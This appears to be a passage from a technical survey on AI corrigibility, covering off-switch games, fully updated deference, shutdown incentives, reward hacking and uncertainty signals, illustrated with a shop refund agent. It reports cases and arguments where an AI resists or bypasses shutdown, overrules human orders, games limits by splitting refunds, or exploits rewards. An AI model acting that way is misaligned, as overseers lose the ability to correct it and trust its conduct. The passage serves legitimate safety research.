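The agent has much less reason to defer if it gives fraud a probability of only 0.001. Acting then earns 9.94 and deferring to a perfect reviewer earns 9.99, a gain of 0.05. The agent has no reason to ask if asking costs more than that, or if the reviewer is wrong more than about once in 200 cases. If its estimate is right, it should act without asking, since the shop wouldn't want to pay that much for each of a thousand checks to catch one bad refund. But the theorem depends on what the agent believes, so it doesn't protect against a confident error. If the true rate of fraud is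 still 0.1 and each question costs 1, the agent pays the claim and earns the shop 4 on average, when deferring would have earned 8.

For a bell-curve belief about U with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the paper gives a formula that separates these effects:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here π′(U) is how quickly the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that the overseer overrides what the agent would have done alone. The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with the overseer's ability to tell good actions from bad. The second term is what the agent would lose if the overrides were random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what to do well enough and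 the toddler doesn't know when stopping is sensible.

Designers can't solve this by making the agent as unsure as possible. The same paper finds that an agent that is more uncertain than its evidence supports is less useful to the overseer, and that the loss is steeper when the agent has more actions to choose from. An agent with no idea what the overseer wants can't tell which actions are worth proposing.

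The game assumes that the agent is uncertain. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have the agent learn what a person likes from their choices between pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. The person chooses unreliably when two options are almost equally good. They again find that the agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is unsure what the person wants. They also note that the agent can learn from these choices how the person ranks the risottos, but never exactly how much better one is than another. Not knowing the exact difference wouldn't give the agent much reason to defer, because the ranking is enough to tell whether a new recipe is better than the old one.

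### Orders from people who make mistakes

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives an agent an order in every round. The agent uses the orders so far to estimate how much the person cares about various features of the result, then takes the action that looks best on that estimate, even if the person ordered a different one. The paper proves that the best possible agent of this type follows every order only if the person always gives the right one. When the person makes mistakes, this agent does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. It obeys less often as it learns, until it follows only the orders that really are best.

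The proof assumes that the agent is considering the right features, so it doesn't justify letting the agent overrule people when that assumption fails. Suppose the refund agent thinks the shop cares only about star ratings and speed. Refusing a claim scores −1 on both, paying part of it scores 0 on both, and paying in full scores +1 on both. A manager orders a partial refund because the rules require one. No weights on stars and speed make the partial refund the single best choice, since its total always falls between the other two. The agent will therefore treat the order as a mistake, however often the manager repeats it.

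In simulations with ten possible actions, agents that lacked some relevant features disobeyed more than they should have, and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. Agents with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than if they had always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards giving an agent too many features. For the shop, that would mean including the refund rules, repeat contact and payment limits even if it isn't sure they all matter.

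They also propose a way for the agent to detect that it is missing features that matter to the person. The agent obeys every order for a trial period, ten orders in their simulations, and checks how often an estimate of what the person wants, based on a single order, would have led it to choose the ordered action. With the right features, this should nearly always happen. If it often doesn't, the agent keeps obeying permanently. In the simulations, agents with missing features did better with this check, and the others did no worse. The check relies on estimating what the person wants by maximum likelihood. This isn't the best method in theory, but it makes the agent follow a first order whenever any set of weights on its features could justify that order.

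### When the agent can see more than the overseer

Real overseers often lack information as well as judgement. The reviewer at the shop may not see the courier's record that the refund agent has just read. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent may then have a good reason not to ask, even if the overseer reasons perfectly.

In their example, an assistant writes code to delete files for someone whose computer runs either an old or a new operating system. The person knows which system it is, and the assistant knows which system the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

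| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person has to decide without knowing what kind of code it is. The average payoff from running the code is −1 on the old system, so the person refuses, and +2 on the new system, so the person agrees. The pair earn 1 on average. They do better, averaging 7/4, if the assistant runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code. This works because old-system code does little harm even on the wrong computer, and the person knows that any question is about the riskier kind.

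Giving the person more information doesn't reliably make the assistant defer more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, letting the person see the full version number raised the average payoff from 1 to 4/3 but led the assistant to ask less often. Letting the assistant send short messages can also make it ask less often. But if asking is free and the assistant can pass on everything it has seen, there is always a best strategy in which it defers every time. This is a reason for the refund agent to send the courier's record and the chat with each case it hands over. Garber and colleagues warn that the payoffs in the model may leave out part of what people care about, in which case skipping the question could be worse than it looks.

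### Errors in the agent's starting beliefs

A mistake in the agent's idea of what people could want is more serious, because the agent then misreads the correction itself. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example caused by a single programming error. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which the agent learns a person's reward from what the person does. In the example, the agent can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which value is correct. But in 10% of cases the agent's code has a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the agent calculates the risky action as worth 2 or 54.

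An agent with this error prefers the risky action whatever the person recommends, since both 2 and 54 are more than 1. The result is disastrous when the error and the bad value coincide, which happens 5% of the time and contributes −2.5 to the average. No outcome in the game is worth more than 2, so the average would be −0.6 even if everything else went perfectly. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty agent will calculate that shutting down is a mistake however unsure it is about whether the action is worth 2 or 54. Theorem 1 and related theorems don't apply, because they require the agent's probabilities to be right, and here the agent doesn't consider the correct reward as a possibility.

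Carey then has the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, whatever the agent calculates. The person can now order the safe action first and shutdown second. A working agent gets a reward of 1 and a faulty one gets 0, for an average of 0.9. This holds only while the agent can't avoid the button, because a faulty agent will take any route to its goal that bypasses it. Rewarding the agent generously for shutting down makes the working agents shut down too, so nothing gets done. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by carrying on works if avoiding the button leaves it slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding the button leaves it even slightly better off.

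Carey also constructs a case where the trial period proposed by Milli and colleagues fails. In the shop, this could be a refund agent that can't tell paying a customer's verified account from paying an account number typed into the chat. Staff always choose the verified account. The agent records each choice as "pay", so it predicts every order and passes the trial. It then starts paying whatever account numbers customers type in.

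Carey's preferred remedy is a shutdown mechanism that is small and simple enough for people to verify, and that would work even when the rest of the system is badly wrong. The agent should also have no incentive to get around the mechanism, and a slight incentive to keep it. The shop can easily meet the first requirement by enforcing its refund limit in the payment system. Removing the incentive to get around the limit is harder, because the agent would have one if it could raise its ratings by splitting a large refund into several small ones.

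### An agent that has learned all it can

An agent can reduce its uncertainty about what people want. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that this undermines the whole approach of relying on that uncertainty to make the agent defer. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* gives the argument in detail. Suppose an AI thinks that one of three goals is right, starts pursuing the first, and notices its programmers walking towards the off switch. It concludes that the first goal is wrong and that the second and third are equally likely.

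If an AI is unsure which of two goals is right and has to choose now, shutting down may be its best option. Suppose a perfect result on either goal is worth 10, and the best compromise scores 5 on each. If the AI left the task to its programmers, they would reach 7 on the right goal. Shutting down is then worth 7 and carrying on is worth 5. But the AI could instead keep itself running, learn which goal is right by watching people, and pursue that one. This is worth close to 10, minus any losses from learning. An AI that expects to learn therefore has a reason to resist shutdown now. The off-switch paper lists this as a limitation, since its theorem assumes that the agent can learn what the overseer wants only from the overseer's decision.

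Arbital argues that making the AI's uncertainty permanent would remove its reason to defer. The AI defers because it believes that what people do depends on which goal is right, and that belief also lets it learn about the goal by watching them. If no evidence could settle its doubt, the AI would average over the possible goals and act as if it had one fixed goal.

An intermediate case leaves more room for deference. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that an agent watching a person may never become certain of the person's goal if the same action is best for two different goals, even if the person makes no mistakes. If every refund that staff approve both follows the rules and pleases the customer, watching them won't reveal which of the two they care about. Asking them about a case where the two conflict would reveal it, so an agent that has learned all it can by watching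 may still have a reason to ask.

The objection is strongest when the agent is unsure about the wrong things. In Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It doesn't know the colour, so it asks, learns that it is red, and makes red paperclips. Similarly, the refund agent might be unsure whether the shop cares more about the ratings of new customers or of loyal ones. Once a manager told it, it would go back to earning high ratings by giving refunds outside the rules.

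The same blog post describes a short exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who worked on both of the Berkeley papers. Russell argues that a rule for learning what people want is real progress, just as an algorithm for square roots improves on guessing the root of a huge number. He also argues that an AI that starts with weak beliefs and refines them gradually would let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper. Yudkowsky agrees that a learning rule could be far simpler than a full description of human values, but argues that if the rule leads to the wrong values, having learned them doesn't make the AI any easier to switch off.

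Both can be right because they assume different things about the prior. If the prior includes what people really want and the agent learns well, then once it has learned everything it will do what they want, and they will seldom need the switch. Arbital accepts this but adds that nobody knows how to write such a prior. The sign error in Carey's example is one ordinary way to get it wrong. So uncertainty about the reward protects people against gaps that the designers anticipated, but not against mistakes in how they described the possibilities. A refund agent that can't disable anything would probably gradually stop handing over cases rather than resist, and more star ratings would only make it more certain.

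Even an agent that knows exactly what people want can have a reason to defer, because it may be wrong about the facts or make errors in carrying out the goal. For example, the reviewer may know, when the agent doesn't, that a courier has been faking deliveries all week. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, counts an agent's goal as "settled" only if the agent sees no value in correction of either kind. For such an agent, the chance that people will override it is only a drawback. This is true even if its goal is to benefit people, since it could make an override less likely without harming anyone, by influencing people or making itself indispensable. An agent that expects its overseers to catch some of its errors has a reason to keep them able to step in. Clark notes disagreement about how many real systems treat their goals as settled.

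### Deference as a separate goal

Corrigibility usually means an agent's willingness to accept correction and shutdown. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an agent that the critics would prefer to one with ordinary uncertainty. It would accept that its whole formula for learning what people want might be wrong, and would therefore let the programmers observe and correct it. This doubt is hard to express mathematically because the agent couldn't treat it as one more probability to average over.

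Another approach is to stop deriving deference from uncertainty and make it a goal in its own right. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the single reward with five separate scores. They cover deferring to the overseer, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding effects that are hard to reverse, and doing the task. The deference score is +1 if the agent waits for the overseer and −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off. The total is a weighted sum with weights α₁ to α₅ in that order. One of the conditions on the weights is

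$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\,\alpha_5$$

where B is the largest possible size of the task payoff. Nothing the agent could gain on truthfulness, caution and the task combined can then make up for acting without waiting.

In the off-switch game, the refund agent that puts the chance of fraud at 0.001 stops asking as soon as a question costs more than 0.05. With Nayebi's weights it asks anyway, because its confidence has no effect on the deference score. An agent that has learned everything about the shop's wishes would ask too. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game the agent's best policy is always to wait when it can, whatever each side knows and even if the overseer makes mistakes. This removes the odd effects of extra information that Garber and colleagues found.

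The proof assumes that the designers have written the scores down correctly. If the agent has to learn them, the probability of a failure is at most a constant times the error. In the one-round version, that error includes the largest mistake the learned scores make in any possible situation, so a single unfamiliar case in which the deference score is badly wrong could make the guarantee useless. Nayebi acknowledges that this leaves the ordinary machine-learning problem of covering enough situations and generalising to new ones. Distribution shift therefore still threatens both the deference score and the reward for the task.

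There are other ways to separate deference from the task. Clark mentions Thornley's proposal to give agents incomplete preferences, which means they don't rank every pair of outcomes. The usual argument for protecting a goal then no longer applies. The corrigibility transformation, a training method, also aims to make agents accept correction.

Nayebi's agent is reliable, but it always asks. The file-deleting assistant would earn 1 instead of 7/4, and the refund agent would send staff every claim, even the one for the cracked blender. The shop could limit the option to wait to claims above, say, €100, but it would have to know in advance which claims need review. Nayebi also proves that an agent can accept correction perfectly and still do more harm than good. To rule this out, the overseer has to stop an action whenever the available information suggests that stopping is better, and stopping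 must itself be harmless on average. If the reviewer is wrong half the time, deferring on the large claims earns 2 instead of 4, yet this agent still defers. But when the reviewer is reliable and the agent badly underestimates fraud, the same policy earns the shop 9 instead of 4, before subtracting the cost of asking.

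## Can an agent detect from its own uncertainty that the reward has failed?

Asking about every claim takes a lot of work, and the refund agent could ask far less often if it had a number that rose whenever its reward was likely to be wrong. Researchers have tried using disagreement among several reward models, how unfamiliar an input looks, and the probability that the policy gives to its own choice. These signals catch some failures, mostly on unfamiliar inputs, but they miss cases where the reward or the agent is wrong and its measured uncertainty is low.

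### Computing the signals

Training a reward model twice on the same data produces different scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) trained ten reward models on the same set of preferences with identical settings. When all ten scored the same correct answer to a question about who created Superman, their scores varied widely. Reward models learn from far less data than language models do, and training involves random choices, so each model makes some errors of its own. Developers can therefore train several reward models, called an ensemble, and use the spread of their scores as a measure of uncertainty.

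Suppose the shop trains three reward models on its past chats and rescales their predicted ratings to run from 0 to 10. For a refund on a software subscription, the models give scores of 8, 8 and 2. The mean is 6. The scores differ from it by 2, 2 and −4, so the population standard deviation is √((4 + 4 + 16)/3), or about 2.83. A cautious agent subtracts some multiple k of this from the mean:

$$r_{\text{cautious}} = \text{mean} - k \times \text{standard deviation}$$

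With k = 1, the result is about 3.2. Statisticians call this a lower confidence bound because the true value should usually lie above it. If the agent pays only claims that score more than 5, it would pay this one if it used the mean but withhold payment if it used the lower bound.

The penalty is the same whichever model is right, so if the score of 2 is the mistake, the agent has held back a good refund. Suppose instead that a claim for a late parcel breaks the shop's rules, but all three models score it 8 because customers gave five stars to similar refunds. The standard deviation is zero, so the lower bound is still 8 and the agent pays the refund.

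A novelty detector measures how far an input lies from the training data. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* does this with a small extra network. On the way to its score, a reward model turns each response into a list of internal numbers. The extra network learns to predict those numbers for typical responses, and its error on a new response serves as the measure of novelty:

$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x, y) = \hat{r}(x, y) - k\,\lVert P(x, y) - T(x, y)\rVert^2$$

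Here $\hat{r}$ is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, T is the list of internal numbers, and P is the prediction. Suppose the squared error is 0.2 on a parcel chat and 1.5 on a subscription chat. With k = 2, a raw score of 8 becomes 7.6 for the parcel and 5 for the subscription. Nobody has to label the typical responses as good or bad. Researchers have also used this kind of prediction error as a bonus to make agents seek out what is new.

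An agent that runs without a reward model still has its policy, and the probabilities the policy assigns to actions show, in one sense, how sure the agent is. It is sure of "pay" at a probability of 0.97 but not at 0.40. Under a rule called MaxProb, the agent asks for help when its highest action probability falls below a threshold. MaxLogit uses the highest logit instead, which is the raw score that the network converts into a probability. Logits of 10 and 5 give two actions the same probabilities as logits of 2 and −3 (99.3% and 0.7%), because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. Unlike MaxProb, MaxLogit can therefore flag a situation where every logit is unusually low.

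All these signals need a threshold. *YRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that can hand control to an expert, uses the threshold that performs best in validation. This requires validation cases where the agent fails much as it will after release, which are hard to get beforehand. *YRC-Bench* considers imitating these cases with a simulated weak agent, but reports a case where its team could not build a weak agent that did about as badly in the training environments as the real agent did in the test environments.

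### Where pessimism has helped

The April 2026 experiments in *From Curiosity to Caution* tested a novelty penalty on best-of-n selection. A 3-billion-parameter language model wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and the team picked one by the reward model's score, by the novelty penalty alone (which favours the most typical answer), or by both. The team trained the novelty detector only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard includes tasks outside mathematics. Each cell below gives the best accuracy at any number of answers, followed by the accuracy at 512.

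| Problems | Reward model alone | Novelty penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The combination worked best on the familiar problems. Its accuracy fell 1.5 points from its peak, so it did not rise quite as steadily as it appears to in the team's main graph, but accuracy with the reward model alone fell nearly 8 points.

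On unfamiliar problems, the penalty helped but the reward model performed badly. On BIG-Bench Hard, selecting by reward from 512 answers was right 1.7% of the time, while ignoring the reward model was right 22.1% of the time. The combined score fell in between because it still gave weight to a reward model that had stopped working. An agent using the combined score would have done better than one that fully trusted the reward, but it would not have detected that it should drop the reward.

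Two examples from the same experiments suggest that the detector may respond to an answer's format rather than its correctness. The reward model ranked one long answer about laundry first out of 1,000, although it was wrong and ignored the required format. The penalty moved it down to 996th, and the team thinks the format was probably the reason. A short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. If the team is right about the format, a wrong answer that followed it might well have kept its high rank.

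Improving the detector's predictions can make it less useful. A larger extra network roughly halved the prediction error but lowered accuracy at 512 answers from 82.2% to 80.2%. The team thinks the larger network became good at predicting unfamiliar answers too. The detector also needs internal numbers that reflect the differences that matter. When the team replaced the reward model's numbers with those of a randomly initialised network, accuracy at the same penalty weight dropped from 81.0% to 74.9%.

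Developers can also apply pessimism during training. Banerjee and colleagues give an example with three actions, where the worst action has the noisiest reward estimate and can easily look like the best. Optimising the estimates directly had a 39% chance of producing a policy worse than the starting one, which picked at random. Accounting for the noise cut that chance to 0.15%. The team also trained 80 language-model policies with each method, and the cautious ones had less variable results.

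Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, discounts a reward when several estimates of an action's long-run value disagree, or when annotators disagree about how good the action is. This reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds with simulated annotators. Annotator disagreement is a useful extra signal for the shop where customers rate similar refunds differently, but it wouldn't help with refunds outside the rules, because customers all like them.

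Both methods depend on assumptions that rule out confident error. Banerjee and colleagues assume in their proof that every score is the true reward plus independent noise that averages zero. Singha assumes that the expected size of the reward's error stays below a limit that rises with the measured uncertainty, and so treats low uncertainty as a sign of a small error.

### Errors that the models share

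The error of each model in an ensemble has a part that all the models share, b, and a part of its own, with standard deviation s. Averaging n models leaves b unchanged and reduces the standard deviation of the other part to s/√n. If b = 3 and s = 2, the mean score is too high by 3, give or take 1, with four models, and by 3, give or take 0.2, with a hundred. The spread among the models estimates s but contains no information about b.

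*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves a corresponding result for the trained policy. It compares a policy optimised on the mean score of n reward models, drawn independently from one training procedure, with a policy optimised on the average of all the models the procedure could produce. As n grows, the gap in true reward between the two policies shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If that average is the true reward, a big enough ensemble removes reward hacking. Otherwise the ensemble converges on the biased reward, which the paper calls "herding not helping". The paper also notes that developers often fine-tune all the models in an ensemble from the same base model, which can give them correlated errors. The shop's three reward models also share their training data, including the five-star ratings for refunds outside the rules.

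The same analysis shows why a shared error can do so much damage. When developers maximise reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting policy, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, where r is the response's reward. If the models all overrate one response by 2 points, its odds against a correctly scored response are $e^{2/\lambda}$ times too high, which is about 7 times at λ = 1 and 55 times at λ = 0.5.

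Some forms of pessimism make errors worse when the reward models agree on them. The theory in Banerjee and colleagues' paper replaces the factor $e^{r/\lambda}$ with $e^{r/(\lambda\sigma^2)}$, where σ² is the variance of the score. For the subscription refund, the scores of 8, 8 and 2 have a mean of 6 and a variance of 8, so the exponent at λ = 1 is 6/8, or 0.75. If the three models all score the parcel refund outside the rules close to 8, with a variance of 0.1, the exponent is 80. The agent then favours the parcel refund most strongly, even though all three models are wrong about it.

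Subtracting a penalty avoids that flaw, but the penalised score is still a proxy reward. An agent that searches for the highest penalised score favours actions that the models all overrate, just as plain best-of-n favours actions that a single model overrates. As the agent searches harder, confident errors should make up a growing share of the remaining mistakes.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that caution early in training can lead to more reward hacking later. They study a different kind of caution, a penalty for moving away from a starting policy while learning from a fixed set of preferences. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with a weak, a medium and a strong penalty, then trained each version further against the mean score of three reward models. The total amount by which the proxy reward exceeded accuracy on GSM8K, their measure of damage,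 was 31.1 with the weak penalty, 43.0 with the medium and 145.8 with the strong.

This is weak evidence because it comes from three settings of a single model family and its explanation conflicts with its own measurements. The abstract attributes the damage to a loss of variety in the model's outputs, but the measured variety was almost identical in all three versions, and the most cautious version gained a little variety during the later training. Part of the argument is that the cautious model's answers were unlike the reward model's training data, but they measured slightly closer to it. The result still undermines the assumption that a cautious starting point makes later training safe. The average disagreement among the reward models rose only from 1.80 to 2.09 while the damage grew nearly fivefold, so a developer watching disagreement would have had little warning.

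### A mentor for the CoinRun agent

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. Plaut's team tested whether uncertainty signals could detect this. They used a CoinRun agent like the one Langosco and colleagues trained, which runs past the coin to the right-hand wall when the coin has been moved. The agent could ask for help from a mentor, a trusted player that goes for the coin. In the first round of experiments, in 2024, the mentor later returned control to the agent. In the 2026 round, by Czempin and others on the team, the mentor played the rest of the level, because the team was mainly interested in high-stakes settings where someone should take over whenever there is substantial doubt.

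The baseline was for the agent to ask the mentor for help at random, with a fixed probability at the start of each level. If the agent alone gets the coin in 80% of levels and the mentor always gets it, asking in a random 20% of levels raises success to 84%. With a perfect detector, the agent would ask only in the 20% of levels it would otherwise fail, and success would reach 100%. A signal is therefore useful only if it leads to more success than random asking at the same rate of requests.

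Two simple rules, MaxProb and Heuristic, did best in 2026. Under Heuristic, the agent asks with the same small probability at every time step, regardless of anything it computes. At 1% per step, it asks in 39% of levels that last 50 steps and 99% of those that last 500. Requests therefore concentrate on levels where the agent has run for a long time without getting the coin.

More sophisticated methods, including an ensemble and two versions of SVDD, did not beat asking at random. SVDD learns a boundary around the training data and flags whatever falls outside it. One version used the game's images and the other used the agent's internal state. Plaut suggests that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than such detectors are usually designed to catch.

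In the 2024 experiments, asking for help consistently improved the agent's results, but methods based on its internal state triggered requests only after it had already gone wrong. The team found signs of a more basic problem, which was that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. Training had given the agent no need to keep track of it. A detector that reads the internal state can't detect a change in something the state leaves out. It could still trigger a request at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin, because in training the agent would hardly ever have stood there with the level still going.

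Even the best rules had only moderate success. Plaut points out that Heuristic works because running to the wall is harmless, and suggests a version of the game in which reaching the wrong goal kills the agent. In that version, a long wait would no longer be a useful sign. A rule based on elapsed time would also seldom flag the refund agent's worst mistakes, because a payment outside the refund rules produces a short chat and a happy customer.

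### Confidence in language models

Most refund agents would run on a language model, which gives a probability to every word or symbol it might write next. Researchers have disagreed about whether these probabilities are a meaningful measure of confidence. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut et al., 2024) tests 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Each model answered with a letter, and the paper uses that letter's probability as the model's confidence.

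The answer depends on how developers trained the model. Base models, trained only to predict text, are well calibrated, and earlier work found that their calibration improves as they become more capable. Models with further training for chat are badly calibrated, and the more capable ones in Plaut's study were no better. But in both groups, answers with higher probabilities were more likely to be right, and this relationship was stronger in more capable models. Plaut concludes that the later training distorts the information about uncertainty but doesn't erase it.

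The two findings are compatible because a model can rank its answers well even when its probabilities are poorly calibrated. Plaut describes a model that puts 0.9 on every right answer and 0.8 on every wrong one. These numbers are poor estimates of accuracy, but a threshold of 0.85 separates right from wrong perfectly. The shop could therefore use the refund agent's probabilities to rank claims, as long as it set the threshold using refunds that staff had already checked and didn't treat 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right.

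Each multiple-choice question had a correct answer that did not depend on any reward. In a refund decision, the agent's probability for "pay" is harder to interpret because it partly reflects how strongly training favoured paying. An agent that earned high scores by giving in to angry customers may assign a probability of 0.99 to paying the next one, whether or not the rules allow it.

Agents also act over many steps. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show that good calibration at each step doesn't ensure good calibration for the whole task. Suppose the refund agent takes ten steps and is right 90% of the time at each. If its errors are independent, it has a 35% chance of completing all ten without a mistake. If the errors always occur together, the chance is 90%, and if they never coincide, it can be zero. The step-by-step confidence is equally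 accurate in all three cases. Lin and colleagues found that errors in real agent runs are linked, so multiplying the confidence of each step would give the wrong probability of success for the whole task.

They also tested confidence on runs of up to 50 steps with four models. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps so far, and elapsed time was also hard to improve on in CoinRun. Combining early and late stages also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run. For example, an agent might state 70% confidence at both stages but succeed in 80% of the early cases and 60% of the late ones. Its average success rate matches its stated confidence, but it is overconfident by 10 points late in the run, when it is about to pay.

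Part of an agent's uncertainty also comes from its tools and surroundings. If a courier's system wrongly records a delivery, the refund agent can be confident in its reasoning and still refuse a valid claim. Lin and colleagues point out that introspection on the model cannot estimate this part of the uncertainty.

### What low uncertainty leaves out

Disagreement among reward models measures how much a score depends on chance differences between their training runs. A novelty detector measures how far an input is from the training data in the features the detector uses, and a policy's action probability measures how strongly the policy favors one action. These signals are useful because they often change when a reward fails on unfamiliar inputs. But none of them is computed by comparing the reward with what the overseer wants, so all three can look normal when a mistake was already in the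 training data or when nothing in training would reveal it.

An agent may not be uncertain even when its training data is ambiguous. The CoinRun training levels were consistent with either the coin or the wall as the goal, and the agent learned to pursue the wall. Once the coin was no longer at the wall, a person who knew both possibilities would have seen a reason to ask which was intended, but the agent's calculations included only the wall.

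Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. Of these claims, 100 concern software subscriptions, and the agent gets 40 of them wrong. The other 60 errors are refunds outside the rules among the 900 parcel claims, where every signal looks normal. If a novelty detector flags all the subscription claims, staff review 100 cases and catch 40 errors. Lowering the threshold further is no better than picking parcel claims at random, so staff would have to review about 450 more claims to catch half of the remaining errors.

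The shop could expose some of these errors by training one of its three reward models on staff decisions about whether refunds followed the rules. That model might score the late-parcel refund 2 while the two trained on star ratings still scored it 8. The spread would then be 2.83 and the lower bound 3.2, so the agent would hold back. The extra information comes from the staff's judgments, and the ensemble would still miss any mistake that staff and customers shared.

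## When should an uncertain agent ask for help?

Even a well-calibrated agent needs a confidence cutoff below which it asks for help instead of acting. Developers can tune this cutoff on test cases, or calculate it if they know how harmful a mistake would be, how burdensome a question would be, and how reliable the helper is.

### Weighing a question against a mistake

Suppose a wrong refund decision costs the shop $200, and a review by a member of staff costs $10. Write p for the chance that the agent decides correctly, q for the chance that the reviewer does, W for the cost of a wrong decision and c for the cost of asking. Acting alone loses (1 − p)W on average. Asking loses c + (1 − q)W, because the shop pays for the review and still bears the reviewer's mistakes. The agent should therefore ask when

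$$(1-p)W > c + (1-q)W, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad p < q - \frac{c}{W}$$

If the reviewer is never wrong, the agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 1 − 10/200, or 95%. An agent that is 90% confident expects to lose $20 by acting and $10 by asking, so it should ask. At 97% it expects to lose $6 by acting, so it should act. If the reviewer errs on 2% of claims, asking loses $14 on average and the cutoff falls to 93%. This is the same comparison as in the off-switch game, except that each question costs $10.

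DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that with a perfect helper and a calibrated agent, 1 − c/W is the only cutoff that minimises expected cost. They also show the effect of a steady bias. An agent that overstates its accuracy by 5 points will act on claims it actually gets right 91% of the time, losing $18 on average when a review would have cost $10. The probability p must be the chance of making the decision the shop wants, not the chance of earning five stars.

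The cutoff also depends on the size of the claim. If a mistake costs $2,000, the agent should ask a perfect reviewer whenever it is less than 99.5% sure. If a mistake costs $20, it should ask only when it is less than 50% sure.

None of this amounts to asking wherever the agent is least sure. What matters is the gap between the reviewer's accuracy and the agent's, which has to exceed c/W, or 5 points in the $200 example. Take two claims:

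| Claim | Agent is right | Reviewer is right | Expected loss from acting | Expected loss from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The courier has lost its records | 60% | 62% | $80 | $86 |
| The order used an unusual discount | 90% | 99% | $20 | $12 |

An agent that asks for help when it is most uncertain would send the first claim to a reviewer and settle the second alone. It should do the reverse, because the reviewer can look up the discount but can't do much about the missing records.

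Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, study the case where asking for help has no penalty, so the best rule is to hand over a case whenever the helper is more likely than the model to be right. They prove that a rule based on a calibrated estimate of the helper's accuracy matches this best rule only if it can separate the cases where the helper is better from the rest. The more specialised the helper's knowledge, the finer the distinctions the rule has to make. In the extreme, the rule would contain so much information about the helper that the helper might no longer be necessary.

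A harder problem arises when the helper's accuracy depends on something the agent can't see. Suppose the agent is right on 85% of one type of claim. Reviewers are right on 99% of the claims with a warehouse photograph and 70% of those without one, and half the claims have photographs. If the agent can't tell which ones do, it can only use the reviewers' average accuracy of 84.5%, so it never asks and loses an average of $30 per claim. Asking only about the claims with photographs would reduce the average loss to $21. Nalisnick and colleagues show that no rule limited to the agent's own information can close this kind of gap in general. Here, the shop could close it by telling the agent which claims have photographs.

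### Asking before a step that nobody can undo

An agent that works in several steps also has to choose when to ask for help. Lin and colleagues argue that the useful quantity is how much an intervention now would improve the result, which they call the intervention advantage, rather than how likely the run is to fail. Two runs can be equally likely to fail even if only one can still be repaired.

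Suppose the refund agent looks up an order, decides, and pays, with a 10% chance of error at each step. A wrong lookup costs $2 if the agent catches it and repeats the search, so a $10 review at that point costs more than it saves. Just before the payment, the same review prevents an expected loss of $20, so it saves $10 on average. After the payment, if the shop can't recover the money, the review saves nothing.

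The best time to ask is usually just before the irreversible step, when the agent has gathered most of its evidence. The reviewer has to check the earlier steps too. If the agent opened the wrong customer's order at the start, every later step may look consistent, and the agent may be confident by the time it pays.

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) tested step-by-step deferral in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and in MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds where stepping on a lava tile can ruin a run. A small language model chose the actions, and a larger one took over any step where the small model's uncertainty about its action passed a threshold. The team set the threshold to fit a budget of calls to the larger model.

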